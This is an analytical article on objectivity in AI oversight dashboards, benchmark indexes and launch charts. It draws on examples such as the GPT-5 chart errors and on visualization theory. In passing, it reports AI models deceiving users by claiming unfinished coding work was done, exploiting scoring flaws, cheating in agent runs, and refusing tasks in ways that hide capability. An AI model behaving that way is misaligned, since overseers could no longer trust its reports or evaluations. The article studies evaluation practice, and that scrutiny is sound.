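# Objectivity in AI Oversight Dashboards and the Critique of Neutral Visualization

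## What AI oversight displays show and what "objective" can mean

An AI oversight display is any chart, table or screen that people use to judge or supervise an AI model. Developers publish such displays when they release a model, outside groups keep public rankings, and staff watch running systems on monitoring screens. Most of these displays look like instrument readings, with a number, a bar or a colored light. Many scholars of data visualization argue that no chart is neutral, because someone chose what to count, what to compare and what to emphasize. Others hold that a display can and should be objective. The disagreement matters in AI because few of the people who rely on these displays can check a model's behavior themselves.

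The Intelligence Index, a public ranking of language models by the company Artificial Analysis, is a typical case. In November 2026 it listed Mistral Large 4, a model from the French developer Mistral, with a score of 26.0. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of such results, recorded the four category scores behind it: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for a category called "general". The 26.0 is their average, allowing for rounding. To produce it, Artificial Analysis had to decide which tests represent intelligence and who or what marks the answers, and it chose to give the four categories equal weight.

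### From a model's behavior to a mark on a screen

Building an index begins with choosing the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine for version 5.0.1 of the index, mostly text-based and all in English. The company also tests visual reasoning, speech and other languages but leaves those results out of the score. Changing the tests can change the score and rank of a model that has not itself changed. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63 points under version 4.1.1. By version 4.3, which included a newer edition of one coding test and a new test of office automation, the same model had 51 points and ranked behind two others with 53.

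The next step is scoring the runs, and the rules differ between tests. In GDP.pdf, one of the nine tests, models reason over long professional documents and get credit for a task only when the answer meets every item on a checklist. The checklists average about 13 items per task, and an answer that meets 12 of 13 earns no credit. GPT-6 Astra led that test in September with 33.2 percent (Artificial Analysis, 2026); the same answers would score higher under a rule with partial credit. The office automation test gives partial credit but drops the score to zero if the model breaks any of the task's guardrails. In a third test, which simulates weeks of business projects, the judges are AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the companies that the index ranks. Artificial Analysis spreads the judging over all three to reduce favoritism toward a judge's own model family.

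Scoring produces a metric, a number computed from a model's behavior by a stated rule. Metrics often use different scales, so the publisher rescales them. The business-project test produces an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess that ranks players by their head-to-head results. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The company sets the rating of GPT-5.5, at its medium setting, to 1,000, which converts to 0.25. The test has a weight of 15 percent, so this result adds 3.75 points to the index. If the company had divided by 1,000 instead, the same work would add 7.5 points.

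The weighted parts add up to a composite index, a single score that combines several metrics. Some of its weights are close to value judgments. In the test of factual knowledge, accuracy counts for 10 percent of the whole index and avoiding made-up answers counts for 5 percent. Someone choosing a model for legal research might well want to reverse those weights.

A publisher can also derive much of the weighting statistically. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presented a composite of nearly 40 tests that estimates each test's difficulty from how overlapping sets of models performed on it. This removes one set of choices, but Epoch AI still makes others. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on a scale it calls arbitrary, and it requires at least four test results per model. It also warns that a model's score may shift as new data arrive about other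 models.

Epoch also publishes a 90 percent confidence interval with each score, a range computed so that, over many repetitions of the measurement, 90 percent of such ranges would contain the true value. Epoch's table of successive frontier models gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.06, with an interval from 145.34 to 148.51, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.63, with an interval from 142.62 to 147.29. The intervals overlap, but whether a reader notices depends on the encoding, the rule that turns a number into something visible, such as bar height, position or color. A chart that uses dots with lines for the intervals makes the overlap plain, while one with two bare bars shows only that o3 scored higher.

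The last step is choosing a label. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, launched a public "AI Dashboard" in late 2025 with a Risk Index from 0 to 100, where lower means safer. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the score is a plain average of six tests, so each counts for a sixth of "risk". One test measures how useful a model's answers are on virology questions relevant to making weapons, and another measures overconfidence on hard academic questions. Claude Opus 4.5, with a score of 33.6, ranked as the safest frontier model at the time. A heading like "average on six tests of bad behavior" would describe the arithmetic just as well and imply much less. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is closer to that literal style, with a panel labeled as the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

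### Who reads which display

Oversight displays differ a lot in who looks at them and how quickly that person has to act.

| Kind of display | Main readers | Purpose | How often people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release chart, which a developer publishes with a new model | Customers, journalists, rival developers | To show the new model's test results | Mostly once, around the launch |
| Public tracker, a regularly updated site | Buyers, researchers, officials, the public | To compare many models on set tests | Now and then, often after a release |
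| Written risk report | Governments, company leaders, safety researchers | To judge how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work | Once or twice, with the argument around the charts |
| Monitoring console | Staff on duty | To notice trouble in a running system and step in | All through a shift, or whenever an alert arrives |

A written report can include context that a tracker panel leaves out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* names its intended readers (governments, industry and the public) and sets each chart beside an explanation. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI asks that reports explain how the evaluators checked for effects that could spoil a result, such as a model exploiting a flaw in the scoring or refusing the task, which hides what it can do. A monitoring console has almost no room for any of this. The most consequential choice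 in its design is often the alert threshold, the score above which the monitor alerts a person.

People call nearly all of these displays dashboards, which obscures the difference between them. In *What Do We Talk About When We Talk About Dashboards?*, Sarikaya, Correll and colleagues (2023) collected 83 examples from software galleries, image searches, social media and research papers, coded each on 15 features, and grouped them into seven clusters. They found that "dashboard" can mean a tiled layout of simple charts and large numbers (the visual sense) or an interactive display for watching data that update in real time (the functional sense). An older definition by the design writer Stephen Few, which they quote, covers only displays used to "rapidly monitor current conditions that require a timely response". Monitoring consoles easily meet this definition. Most public AI trackers are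 dashboards in the visual sense but would not meet it, because nobody has to respond quickly when a ranking changes.

The team began with a narrower view. In the Data Stories podcast episode *The "Dashboard Conspiracy" with Lyn Bartram and Alper Sarikaya*, Bartram recalled that she came from control room design and her co-authors from business software, and that they argued heatedly over what belonged in the collection. They eventually decided against a single definition. Sarikaya said that many people use "dashboard" almost as a synonym for a portal to data.

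Sarikaya and colleagues found that dashboards' features varied with their purpose. They sorted dashboards by the decisions they support: strategic decisions over a long horizon, tactical decisions that refine a method, and operational decisions about what is happening now. In the cluster that supports operational decisions, most dashboards marked a goal or a warning level. The 13 dashboards in the cluster for the general public tended to have neither alerts nor such marks. Their designers set out the data plainly and left the conclusion to the viewer. Yet the same paper reports from its literature review that data views "are not neutral although they convey the impression of objectivity". In one of its cases, a community dashboard on public safety, planners had previously described neighborhoods by their strengths, such as social cohesion. The available data were about crime and code violations,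 and the conversation moved to those.

The clusters are weaker evidence than the counts suggest, because the study coded images of dashboards from a deliberately mixed sample and did not observe anyone using one. A later paper, *Finding Their Data Voice* (Tory, Bartram and colleagues, 2023), partly fills that gap. It found that users frequently take data and screenshots out of dashboards and rebuild them into something else. A tracker panel can therefore easily end up on a slide without its methodology page.

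### Three senses of "objective"

People who call a display objective may mean any of three things. The first is fidelity, which means the marks match the data. For example, a bar for 40 is twice as tall as a bar for 20, and both numbers are the ones the test produced. The second is neutrality, which means the display favors no interest, question or conclusion. The third is procedural objectivity, which means the maker follows public rules fixed in advance rather than choosing case by case to suit what they want to show.

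A display can have fidelity but lack neutrality. Suppose Mistral had drawn a release chart for Large 4 with only two bars from the Intelligence Index, 40.6 for knowledge work and 31.7 for general. If the bars were drawn to scale from zero, they would show both scores accurately. But the chart would leave out 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science, so readers would think better of the model than the four scores together support. Whether the chart had procedural objectivity would depend on whether Mistral had committed to those two categories before it saw the results, which readers couldn't tell from the chart.

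A display can also follow an impartial procedure without being neutral. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of outside experts grade nine companies on their safety practices twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) calls the exercise "impartial" and, in the next sentence, says it aims to create reputational pressure on companies to meet higher standards. A display with that aim is not neutral about whether companies should do more for safety, but it can still be impartial among them if the panel applies the same criteria to all. This impartiality matters to the companies because their grades differ. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

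Procedural objectivity also has limits. Artificial Analysis promises evaluation that is "standardized", "unbiased" and "transparent", and it does publish its prompts, weights and formulas. It uses "unbiased" fairly narrowly, to mean that a model should not lose points for a correct answer in an unexpected format. The test settings are not fully standardized, since a developer may recommend a different setting for the randomness of its model's answers, and the limit on answer length varies by model. The rules are also "fixed in advance" only within a version, and the index went from version 4.1.1 to version 5.0.1 between August and November 2026.

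### How chart designers use the words

Working designers also disagree about these ideas. For *The Social Construction of Visualizations*, Dhawka and Dasgupta (2025) interviewed 17 people in the United States who make charts of race and gender data. The interviews lasted up to an hour each, and all the participants had at least two years of professional experience. The first 12 answered notices on Reddit and in a professional society's newsletter. Most of them were men in public policy jobs, so the researchers wrote to women in data journalism and added five more participants. The final group had nine men and eight women, and 12 of the 17 were white.

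The interviewers asked about neutrality but not objectivity, which participants brought up themselves, some of them as the better goal. A designer at a US government agency described the job as "not necessarily to be neutral. It's to be objective". Another participant associated neutrality with inaction. Neither explained what objectivity would require, though it evidently allowed for pointing out a problem. A third participant, a data journalist, thought pure objectivity and pure neutrality were equally impossible because everyone brings a perspective to the work. The journalist still thought that a chart should give a complete picture and be hard to discredit, and that work that openly pushes a cause loses readers' trust even when it is credible.

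Several designers had faced distrust from their audiences. One stopped adding arrows to charts to show where the problem lay after readers objected that the arrows were only the designer's opinion. Another worked in public health during the COVID-19 pandemic, where audiences who did not trust the agency demanded the raw data so they could analyze it themselves. Both stories suggest why a plain readout appeals to people who publish contested numbers. Removing the arrows takes away one visible judgment, but the choice of what to count remains and is harder to see. Dhawka and Dasgupta add that charts without an interpretation may be easier to misuse.

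Seventeen interviews cannot show how common these opinions are, and the authors say that the sample leaned white and male. Race and gender are also categories with a long political history, which is less obviously true of a coding test. The study does establish that experienced designers use "objective" and "neutral" to mean different things, and that some want one without the other.

### Three views and what divides them

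On one view, a display should aim at objectivity. Its makers will fall short, but fidelity and public rules are real standards, and a chart that meets them is better than one that does not. On a second view, no display is neutral, and looking objective is a problem because it hides the choices behind the display from the people who most need to see them. On a third view, the argument about representation can be set aside for monitoring displays, which should be judged by whether their operators catch the failures and how much time they lose to false alarms.

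Much of the disagreement is about facts. Defenders of objectivity would have less to worry about if readers reached the same conclusions however a designer drew the data, but critics expect framing effects, where presentation alone changes what readers conclude. The two sides also disagree about whether the facts about a metric determine how to chart it or allow several honest charts that suggest different conclusions. Another dispute is over how much it matters that a model's developer, rather than an outsider, publishes the result. Nearly everyone recommends disclosing the choices behind a chart, but disclosure helps only if it improves readers' judgment.

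## The case for objectivity as the aim of a display

Defenders of objectivity usually start by treating a chart as an instrument for finding out what the data contain, so they think a good chart shows the reader the numbers with as little influence from its maker as possible. Four books that shaped the teaching of chart design, and much of the software for it, take roughly this position. *A Critical Reflection on the Values and Assumptions in Data Visualization* (Saharan, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collects passages from these books in order to criticize them, but the passages also state the position well.

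Jacques Bertin, a French cartographer, called graphics "the rational part of the world of images" in *Semiology of Graphics* (1967). He held that the users of a graphic settle beforehand what each sign means and agree "to discuss them no further". A painting can mean different things to different viewers, but a bar twice as tall as its neighbor means twice the quantity. If two graphics both answer a question correctly and completely, Bertin considered the one that takes less time to read better.

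The statistician John Tukey compared data analysis to "detective work" in *Exploratory Data Analysis* (1977), which implies that there is something to find. Leland Wilkinson, also a statistician, wrote more bluntly in *The Grammar of Graphics* (2005) that making statistical graphics "is not an art" and that designers cannot move a point or recolor an object "without lying about our data". He broke charts down into explicit rules for turning data into marks, and popular charting programs such as ggplot2 use his scheme. Once a user declares that height stands for score, the program computes every height. Tamara Munzner, a computer scientist, wrote in *Visualization Analysis and Design* (2014) that a common goal is to help people "generate and check hypotheses" faster, and she ranked encodings by how well they reveal patterns.

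Students still learn a version of this. Koop (2022), in lecture slides for a university course, gives two principles. A chart should show all the data in the dataset and nothing more, and the most important attributes should be the most noticeable. The first principle is close to fidelity. It rules out, for example, coloring AI developers from pale to dark when the data contain no ranking of them. The second requires a judgment from outside the data about which attributes are most important.

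### How accurately people read different encodings

If a chart is an instrument, it should be possible to test how well people read it. Two statisticians at AT&T Bell Laboratories set out to do this. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, complained that chart design was "largely unscientific" and proposed to rank encodings by the accuracy of the judgments they require. Their order, from most to least accurate, was:

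1. Position along a common scale
2. Position along separate but identical scales
3. Length, direction and angle
4. Area
5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and color saturation

They drew this hypothesis partly from earlier work on perception. According to one well-supported law, perceived size *p* relates to actual size *a* by *p = k·a^α*, where *k* is a constant. The exponent α tends to be close to 1 for length, lower for area and lower still for volume. If it were 0.8 for area, a circle with twice the area of another would look only about 1.7 times as large, so a reader of a bubble chart would underestimate the difference.

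Cleveland and McGill then tested part of the ranking in two experiments, each with 51 usable participants. In the first, people looked at bar charts with two marked bars or segments and quickly judged what percentage the smaller was of the larger. In some charts both marks started from the same baseline, so people could compare positions. In others the segments floated at different heights within stacked bars, so people had to compare lengths. Errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large for length as for position. In the second experiment people read the same numbers from pie charts and bar charts, and errors were 1.96 times as large for the pies. The pie chart did better in only 3 of 40 comparisons. Participants with technical jobs were no more accurate than those without.

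The experiments covered only position, length and angle, so the lower half of the list rested on theory. In a follow-up, *An experiment in graphical perception*, Cleveland and McGill tested six kinds of judgment and again found position best, followed by length, then angle and slope, then area.

Cleveland and McGill claimed that accurate judgments make it easier to see patterns correctly. They did not think that reading off exact values was the main purpose of a chart, since a table would do that better. One of their examples is an eighteenth-century chart by William Playfair, with one curve for England's exports to the East Indies and another for its imports. The trade gap rose and fell sharply around 1760, but readers can easily miss this because they have to judge the vertical distance between two sloping lines. When Cleveland and McGill plotted the gap as its own curve, the peak was obvious.

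More recent work supports the top of the ranking, but not a single ranking for every purpose. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) showed 105 people single marks without axes or gridlines. Position and length kept their overall advantage when people estimated values. When people had a tenth of a second to notice an odd mark among others, area gave the highest detection rate and length ranked near the middle, though the researchers caution that other cues in the images may have helped people detect differences in area. This matters for monitoring consoles, where staff often need to notice a change before measuring it. The best encoding therefore depends on the task, but once someone has specified the task, experiments determine the answer and the designer's taste matters little.

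### The lie factor

Edward Tufte, an American statistician and writer on design, proposed a measure of distortion in *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information* (1983):

**lie factor = size of the effect in the graphic ÷ size of the effect in the data**

The size of an effect is the change from a first value to a second, divided by the first. A faithful chart has a lie factor of 1, and Tufte regarded anything above 1.05 or below 0.95 as substantial distortion. In his best-known example, a newspaper drew US fuel economy standards as lines across a picture of a road. The standards rose from 18 to 27.5 miles per gallon, or 53 percent, but the lines grew from 0.6 to 5.3 inches, or 783 percent, so the lie factor was 783 divided by 53, or 14.8.

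The same arithmetic works for charts of AI models' test scores. Suppose one model scores 69.1 percent on a test and another scores 74.9, which is 8.4 percent higher. Bars that start at zero have a lie factor of 1. If the axis starts at 60, the bars are 9.1 and 14.9 units tall, so the second looks 64 percent taller and the lie factor is 7.6. The formula measures only the drawing, so experiments on truncated axes are needed to find out how much such bars mislead readers. The formula also has no obvious value for a chart of dots, which have a position but no height.

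### The GPT-5 launch charts

OpenAI's livestream launch of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, included several badly drawn charts. One showed results on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix a described problem in a body of code. GPT-5's bar had two stacked parts, 52.8 percent without "thinking" (extended reasoning before the answer) and another 22.1 points with it, for a total of 74.9 percent (timkellogg.me, *Bluesky Thread*, 2025). Two older OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 69.1 and 30.8 percent. The statistics blog FlowingData pointed out that these two models' bars were the same height, although o3's score was 2.24 times GPT-4o's. The 52.8 percent part of GPT-5's bar was nearly twice as tall as o3's bar, despite representing a lower score, according to Landymore in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors*.

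A second chart compared how often GPT-5 and o3 deceived users on coding tasks, such as by claiming to have finished work they had not done. The bars were labeled 50.0 percent for GPT-5 and 47.4 percent for o3, but o3's bar was roughly three times as tall, as PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* noted.

The lie factor puts a number on each mismatch. A minus sign here means that the bars showed a change in the wrong direction.

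| Comparison | Change in the numbers | Change in bar height | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score, from GPT-4o to o3 | +124% | 0% | 0 |
| Coding score, from o3 to GPT-5 without thinking | −24% | nearly +100% | about −4 |
| Deception rate, from GPT-5 to o3, with the printed 50.0 | −5% | about +200% | about −40 |
| Deception rate, from GPT-5 to o3, with the corrected 16.5 | +187% | about +200% | about 1.1 |

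The last two rows describe the same pair of bars. On the deception chart, OpenAI had drawn the bars about right but printed the wrong number for GPT-5. PC Gamer reported that the revised chart gave 16.5 percent, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists the rates as 0.17 for GPT-5 with thinking and 0.47 for o3. OpenAI drew the bars wrong on the coding chart, but the numbers were right, since *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the same 74.9 and 69.1 as the livestream. These errors match the explanation from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*. He wrote that the company had drawn the bars wrongly on one slide and that "on another slide we screwed up numbers", and he blamed tired people working late.

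The coding chart greatly exaggerated GPT-5's lead. Assuming the two parts of its bar were in proportion to each other, the whole bar was around 2.7 times as tall as o3's, although GPT-5's score was only 8.4 percent higher. The deception label made GPT-5 look slightly worse than its predecessor, but Tech.co mistakenly reported that the charts made GPT-5 seem better at avoiding deception than it was. The mistake was easy to make because a mismatch between a bar and its label shows that one of them is wrong, but a reader needs the data to tell which.

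The episode gives defenders of objectivity a good argument. Viewers could call the charts wrong only because they shared a standard that did not depend on what OpenAI wanted to show or what they thought of the company. They knew that bar height represented the score, and the heights did not match the scores. Nobody defended equal bars for 69.1 and 30.8 as one legitimate perspective among several. OpenAI apologized and replaced the charts on its website, but there would have been nothing to correct if charts only expressed their makers' interests.

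I think this argument refutes the claim that there is no fact about whether a chart is right. But it establishes less than it may seem to, because fidelity is the easiest of the three senses of objectivity to check. Viewers caught the errors in seconds because OpenAI had printed the numbers beside the bars. If someone had typed 50.0 into charting software that followed Wilkinson's rules, the bar would have matched its label, and the wrong figure would have been much harder to spot.

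Even with the right numbers and bar heights, the corrected coding chart could mislead. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) states that all its runs used a fixed subset of 477. OpenAI listed the other 23 by name and said that the solutions to them did not reliably pass on its own systems. The omission hardly affects the comparison with o3, which ran on the same subset. It matters more for the comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose published score was 74.5 percent. GPT-5's 74.9 percent of 477 is about 357 problems. Its score on the full test would have been about 71 percent if it had failed all 23 missing problems and 76 percent if it had solved them all, so the data do not show which model was ahead. OpenAI also gave GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly, and said that the same prompt did not help o3. The lie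 factor cannot reveal any of this, because it measures only whether a chart's proportions match its numbers.

### Rules as an answer to distrust

One way to deal with such choices is to take them out of the maker's hands. In *Objectivity* (2007), historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison trace the history of this ideal through scientific atlases, the books of pictures from which researchers learned what a plant, a crystal or an organ should look like. Eighteenth-century atlas makers freely improved on what they saw and drew an ideal specimen that no single plant matched. By the middle of the nineteenth century, many scientists had come to distrust such improvements and adopted procedures, often photographic, to keep their own wishes from influencing the images. Daston and Galison call this mechanical objectivity.

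Daston and Galison open with the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as neat, symmetrical shapes. When he photographed the splashes in the 1890s, they turned out to be irregular. Mechanical objectivity does not require a machine, since a rule that everyone applies in the same way can serve the same purpose. Its drawback is that a photograph includes the dust and oddities of one specimen, and Daston and Galison describe how twentieth-century scientists brought back trained judgment to interpret what their instruments recorded.

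Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, argues that experts give up their discretion and turn to impersonal rules when other people distrust them. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants said that figures alone often mislead and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgment. Government regulators wanted standard categories that investors could trust, and the accountants largely lost. Porter takes their dependence on standard numbers as a sign of weakness, because a more trusted profession would have kept the right to interpret them.

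His longest example is the US Army Corps of Engineers. From 1936, a law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could be authorized. Electric utilities and railroads, which saw public dams and canals as unfair competition, sent representatives to Congress to attack the Corps' figures, and the Corps had to explain its methods in more and more detail. The worst dispute was with another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over a dam on the Kings River in California. The two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. After more than a decade of open fighting, uniform methods seemed the only way to avoid another such dispute, even though both agencies would lose some independence.

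Porter describes numbers as a "technology of distance", useful for persuading people who do not know the expert and have no particular reason to trust them. Most readers of a public tracker are in this position, which helps explain why Artificial Analysis publishes its weights and formulas. Rules can persuade these readers in a way that fidelity can't.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 raised a problem like the Kings River one. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the model scored 63 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the test's standard harness (the set of tools around a model) and 99.9 percent with a powerful one. A designer could chart either score accurately. A rule that every release chart must use the standard harness would settle which score to show before anyone knew whom the choice favored.

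OpenAI changed some of Astra's other numbers after first posting them. The announcement gave a hallucination rate, the share of made-up answers, of 4.2 percent for Astra and 12.2 percent for its predecessor. Within hours OpenAI had changed these figures to 2 and 9.4 percent, and by the next evening it had restored the originals. In bars drawn to scale, the predecessor's would have gone from 2.9 times as tall as Astra's to 4.7 times and back, and every version would have had a lie factor of 1. OpenAI told Forlini that the fixes were meant to give its best estimate of the performance available to users, and some of the other changes favored Anthropic's models. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, thought such late changes were normal but wanted it to become standard for companies to report what changed in the test when they revise a score. Such reporting would be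 a small step toward procedural objectivity.

But Porter also describes the limits of rules. He compares them to the tax code, where accountants look for loopholes, the authorities write new regulations to close them, and the accountants then look for loopholes in those. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini about a similar practice called "benchmaxxing", in which developers rerun a test under different conditions to get the highest score. Porter also observes that legal accounts can be thoroughly misleading. Rules make it harder for a maker to bend the result, but someone still has to choose good rules, and following them does not guarantee that readers get the information they need.

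### The whole truth as a standard

In *Objectivity in Storytelling, Spatial Narratives, and Data Journalism*, Pingel (2025) defends objectivity and takes up this problem of missing information. He was responding to a movement among mapmakers toward telling stories from an openly stated point of view. Many in that movement, like many journalists, want to replace objectivity with honesty about one's own perspective, because they think that selecting information always imparts a viewpoint. Pingel calls his defense limited, since he accepts that perfect objectivity is out of reach and that some stories should be told from a particular standpoint. But he argues that an ideal can have value even if nobody fully attains it.

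Pingel separates objectivity from neutrality. Judges and juries are supposed to be objective, and their job is to decide which claims are true, so an objective writer can reject a false claim without giving it equal time. He also separates objectivity from accuracy, which concerns only whether what someone said is true. He thinks objectivity adds a duty to look for other relevant facts, including those that spoil the story, and to combine several perspectives into one account. A storyteller is tempted to leave out facts that don't fit, and can excuse this by saying that others are free to tell their own story.

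He replies that every map leaves things out "only in a trivial sense". To him, the whole truth means all the truths that matter to the story, not every truth. He adds that a flat map is itself a view from nowhere, since no one can be directly above every place at once, and that this is why people find it useful.

Pingel also argues that completeness earns trust, but the evidence is weak. He cites a study in which 60 people said they doubted any single news source would tell them everything relevant. That shows people notice and resent omissions, but not that they would trust a fuller account, particularly one from a source they already dislike.

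The standard is still more demanding than fidelity, and it works well on some of the AI cases. A release chart for Astra that showed only 99.9 percent would be accurate but would fail the standard, because the 63 percent changes what a reader should conclude. But deciding which truths matter is difficult. A company that wants a coding assistant for an English-speaking team may not mind that the Intelligence Index omits other languages, but one that answers customers in Indonesian would consider the omission serious.

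## The case that no display is neutral

Critics of neutral visualization begin with the problem that Pingel leaves open. If the truths that matter depend on who is asking, whoever makes a display has to decide whose questions to answer. Critics from the philosophy of science, the humanities, design research and urban studies give different reasons for thinking that nobody can make this decision neutrally. Most of their reasons support the fairly modest claim that every display reflects choices that serve some purposes better than others. Some of their phrasing suggests that no display is more objective than another, which is a much bolder claim and needs a good deal more support.

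### Seeing from somewhere

Many later critics draw on *Situated Knowledges*, an essay in which the American theorist of science Donna Haraway (1988) attacked what she called "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". One of her examples is a book for the National Geographic Society's hundredth anniversary, which presented color "snapshots" of the outer planets as if the reader were sharing the moment of discovery. The pictures were reconstructions from digital signals, with enhanced colors.

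Haraway argued that every eye and instrument picks up some features of the world and misses others. Her dogs, with few color-sensitive cells and a keen sense of smell, got different information from a walk than she did. She called knowledge "situated" because it comes from a particular position with particular equipment. She did not think the pictures were fake, but she objected to images and claims whose position nobody can locate, because nobody can then hold their makers responsible.

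Composite indexes are open to the criticism that no display is neutral. Mistral Large 4's score of 26.0 looks neutral, but the index behind it suits someone who works in English, mostly with text, and who cares as much about science as about coding. A reader can work this out from Artificial Analysis' methodology page, but not from the score alone.

### Data as something taken

Johanna Drucker, who studies books and visual design, made a related argument about the data themselves. In *Humanities Approaches to Graphical Display* (2011), she complained that humanities scholars had borrowed charting tools from the sciences along with an assumption that knowledge is certain and independent of the observer. She proposed replacing "data", from the Latin for "given", with "capta", from the Latin for "taken".

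One of her examples is a bar chart of new novels by year of publication. Even this simple-looking count required someone to decide what qualifies as a novel and why the year of printing matters more than the years of writing. In a later book, which the review *Visual Interpretations and Humanistic Interfaces* quotes, Drucker wrote that no data "pre-exist their parameterization", meaning that people must decide what to count before they can count it. The same applies to AI metrics. A model has no hallucination rate until someone defines what counts as a made-up answer and picks the questions.

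Choosing which data to take is different from making up the result. Someone testing a river for lead chooses where to take a sample but not how much lead is in it. Perhaps for this reason, some people who accept Drucker's point don't like her word "capta". *Why Digital Humanists Should Emphasize Situated Data over Capta* (Lavin, 2021) recommends "situated data", which keeps the word "data" and adds Haraway's idea of position.

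Michael Correll, then a researcher at the dashboard software company Tableau, drew ethical consequences from the same idea in *Ethical Dimensions of Visualization Research* (2018). He objected to designers who see themselves as middlemen with no responsibility for how the numbers were gathered. "The world does not spontaneously quantify, curate, or data-mine itself," he wrote. What people choose not to collect matters too. Computer vision test sets contained too many white faces, and companies then sold products that failed to detect people with darker skin accurately.

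Correll also reprints a table from Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense*, which lists the ships of the British navy in 1757 and gives their total cost, with guns, as £3.5 million. The figures were originally for accounting, but Paine used them to argue that America could afford a fleet and should seek independence. Correll takes this to show that such data were never apolitical. But the example also shows that a dataset's original purpose does not limit what readers can do with it, since Britain's own accounts were useful to its opponents.

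### How plain charts persuade

A critic of neutrality also has to explain why charts look neutral if they are not. Jessica Hullman and Nick Diakopoulos did much to start this discussion among visualization researchers with *Visualization Rhetoric* (2011). They examined charts that tell a story, such as news graphics, and found persuasive choices at four levels: the data, the visual form, the written annotations and the interactive controls. A designer can influence readers, even unintentionally, by leaving out a group, setting a baseline or choosing which view opens first. They also counted citing a data source as a rhetorical technique, because it signals that the maker is trustworthy.

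Helen Kennedy and colleagues, in *The work that visualisation conventions do* (2016), identified four features that make a chart seem factual: a two-dimensional viewpoint, a clean layout, geometric shapes and lines, and a stated data source. These features have little to do with whether the numbers are right. For example, OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-5 had flat, tidy bars but were faulty.

In *Data Feminism* (2020), Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein argue that a plain style with no visible author makes people less likely to ask questions about power, such as who collected the data, who benefits and who had no say. They also deny that removing emotion makes a chart neutral. One of their examples is a graphic by the design firm Periscopic about people killed by guns in the United States. It draws each life as an arc that changes color at the age of death and continues to the age the person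 might have reached. A bar chart of deaths would leave out those lost years, and they regard that omission as a choice too.

Critics of neutral visualization are right that the arcs and the bar chart both involve choices, but the arcs require readers to accept more. The arcs depend on an estimate of how long each victim would otherwise have lived, while the bar chart needs only a count of deaths. Someone could reasonably prefer the arcs for conveying loss and the bars for checking whether deaths rose.

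A better case against the plain style is a set of charts that W.E.B. Du Bois, the American sociologist and civil rights activist, made for the 1900 Paris Exhibition. Correll describes them as relatively straightforward, with little commentary, but Du Bois meant them as part of an argument about the progress of Black Americans and the dangers they faced. A reader can't tell from their restraint whether Du Bois wanted to persuade, or conclude from it that the figures were wrong.

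Saharan and colleagues trace the appeal of plain, rule-based charts to the field's textbooks. They read mainly the prefaces, introductions and opening chapters of five books: the four by Bertin, Tukey, Wilkinson and Munzner, and Colin Ware's *Visual Thinking for Design* (2010). The four researchers discussed the passages regularly over several months, focusing on differences between the texts and between their own views instead of seeking consensus. They left out Tufte because other critics had already covered him thoroughly.

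They found three values. Universality is the hope that anyone can read a well-made chart, because people share the same visual system. Objectivity, as they describe it, assumes that data are neutral and that neutral design is possible. Efficiency means getting the reader to an insight quickly. They challenge each value with evidence or alternatives. Against universality, for example, they cite a 2025 study in which most city dwellers saw a shape, such as a triangle, implied by partial outlines, and most rural villagers did not. They teach with these books and tools themselves, and they want to keep these values and add others.

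They infer a claim of neutrality too quickly from a claim of fidelity. When Wilkinson wrote that designers cannot move a point "without lying about our data", he was saying that marks should match numbers. He could have believed that even if he thought the numbers came from a biased survey. Bertin even concedes that the meanings of a graphic's signs are conventional when he says that its users "agree" on them. Authors also use opening chapters to promote their subject, so these five are better evidence of what the field advertises than of what its careful practitioners believe.

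### What a dashboard screens out

The word "dashboard", which dates from 1846, first meant a board or leather apron that kept mud from splashing into a carriage. Media scholar Shannon Mattern applies this image to the dashboards that city governments use in her history of them, *Mission Control* (Places Journal, 2015). In her metaphor, the "mud" that a city dashboard keeps out is whatever officials cannot easily measure, along with the untidy details of how they got the numbers they show.

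Her history of the car dashboard shows the display gaining detail and then losing it. The Model T Ford of 1908 had one instrument, which measured electric current, and drivers checked the fuel with a stick. Manufacturers added gauges as they learned to measure more. By the mid-1950s, though, most models had a warning light in place of the oil gauge, which showed that there was a problem but not how serious it was.

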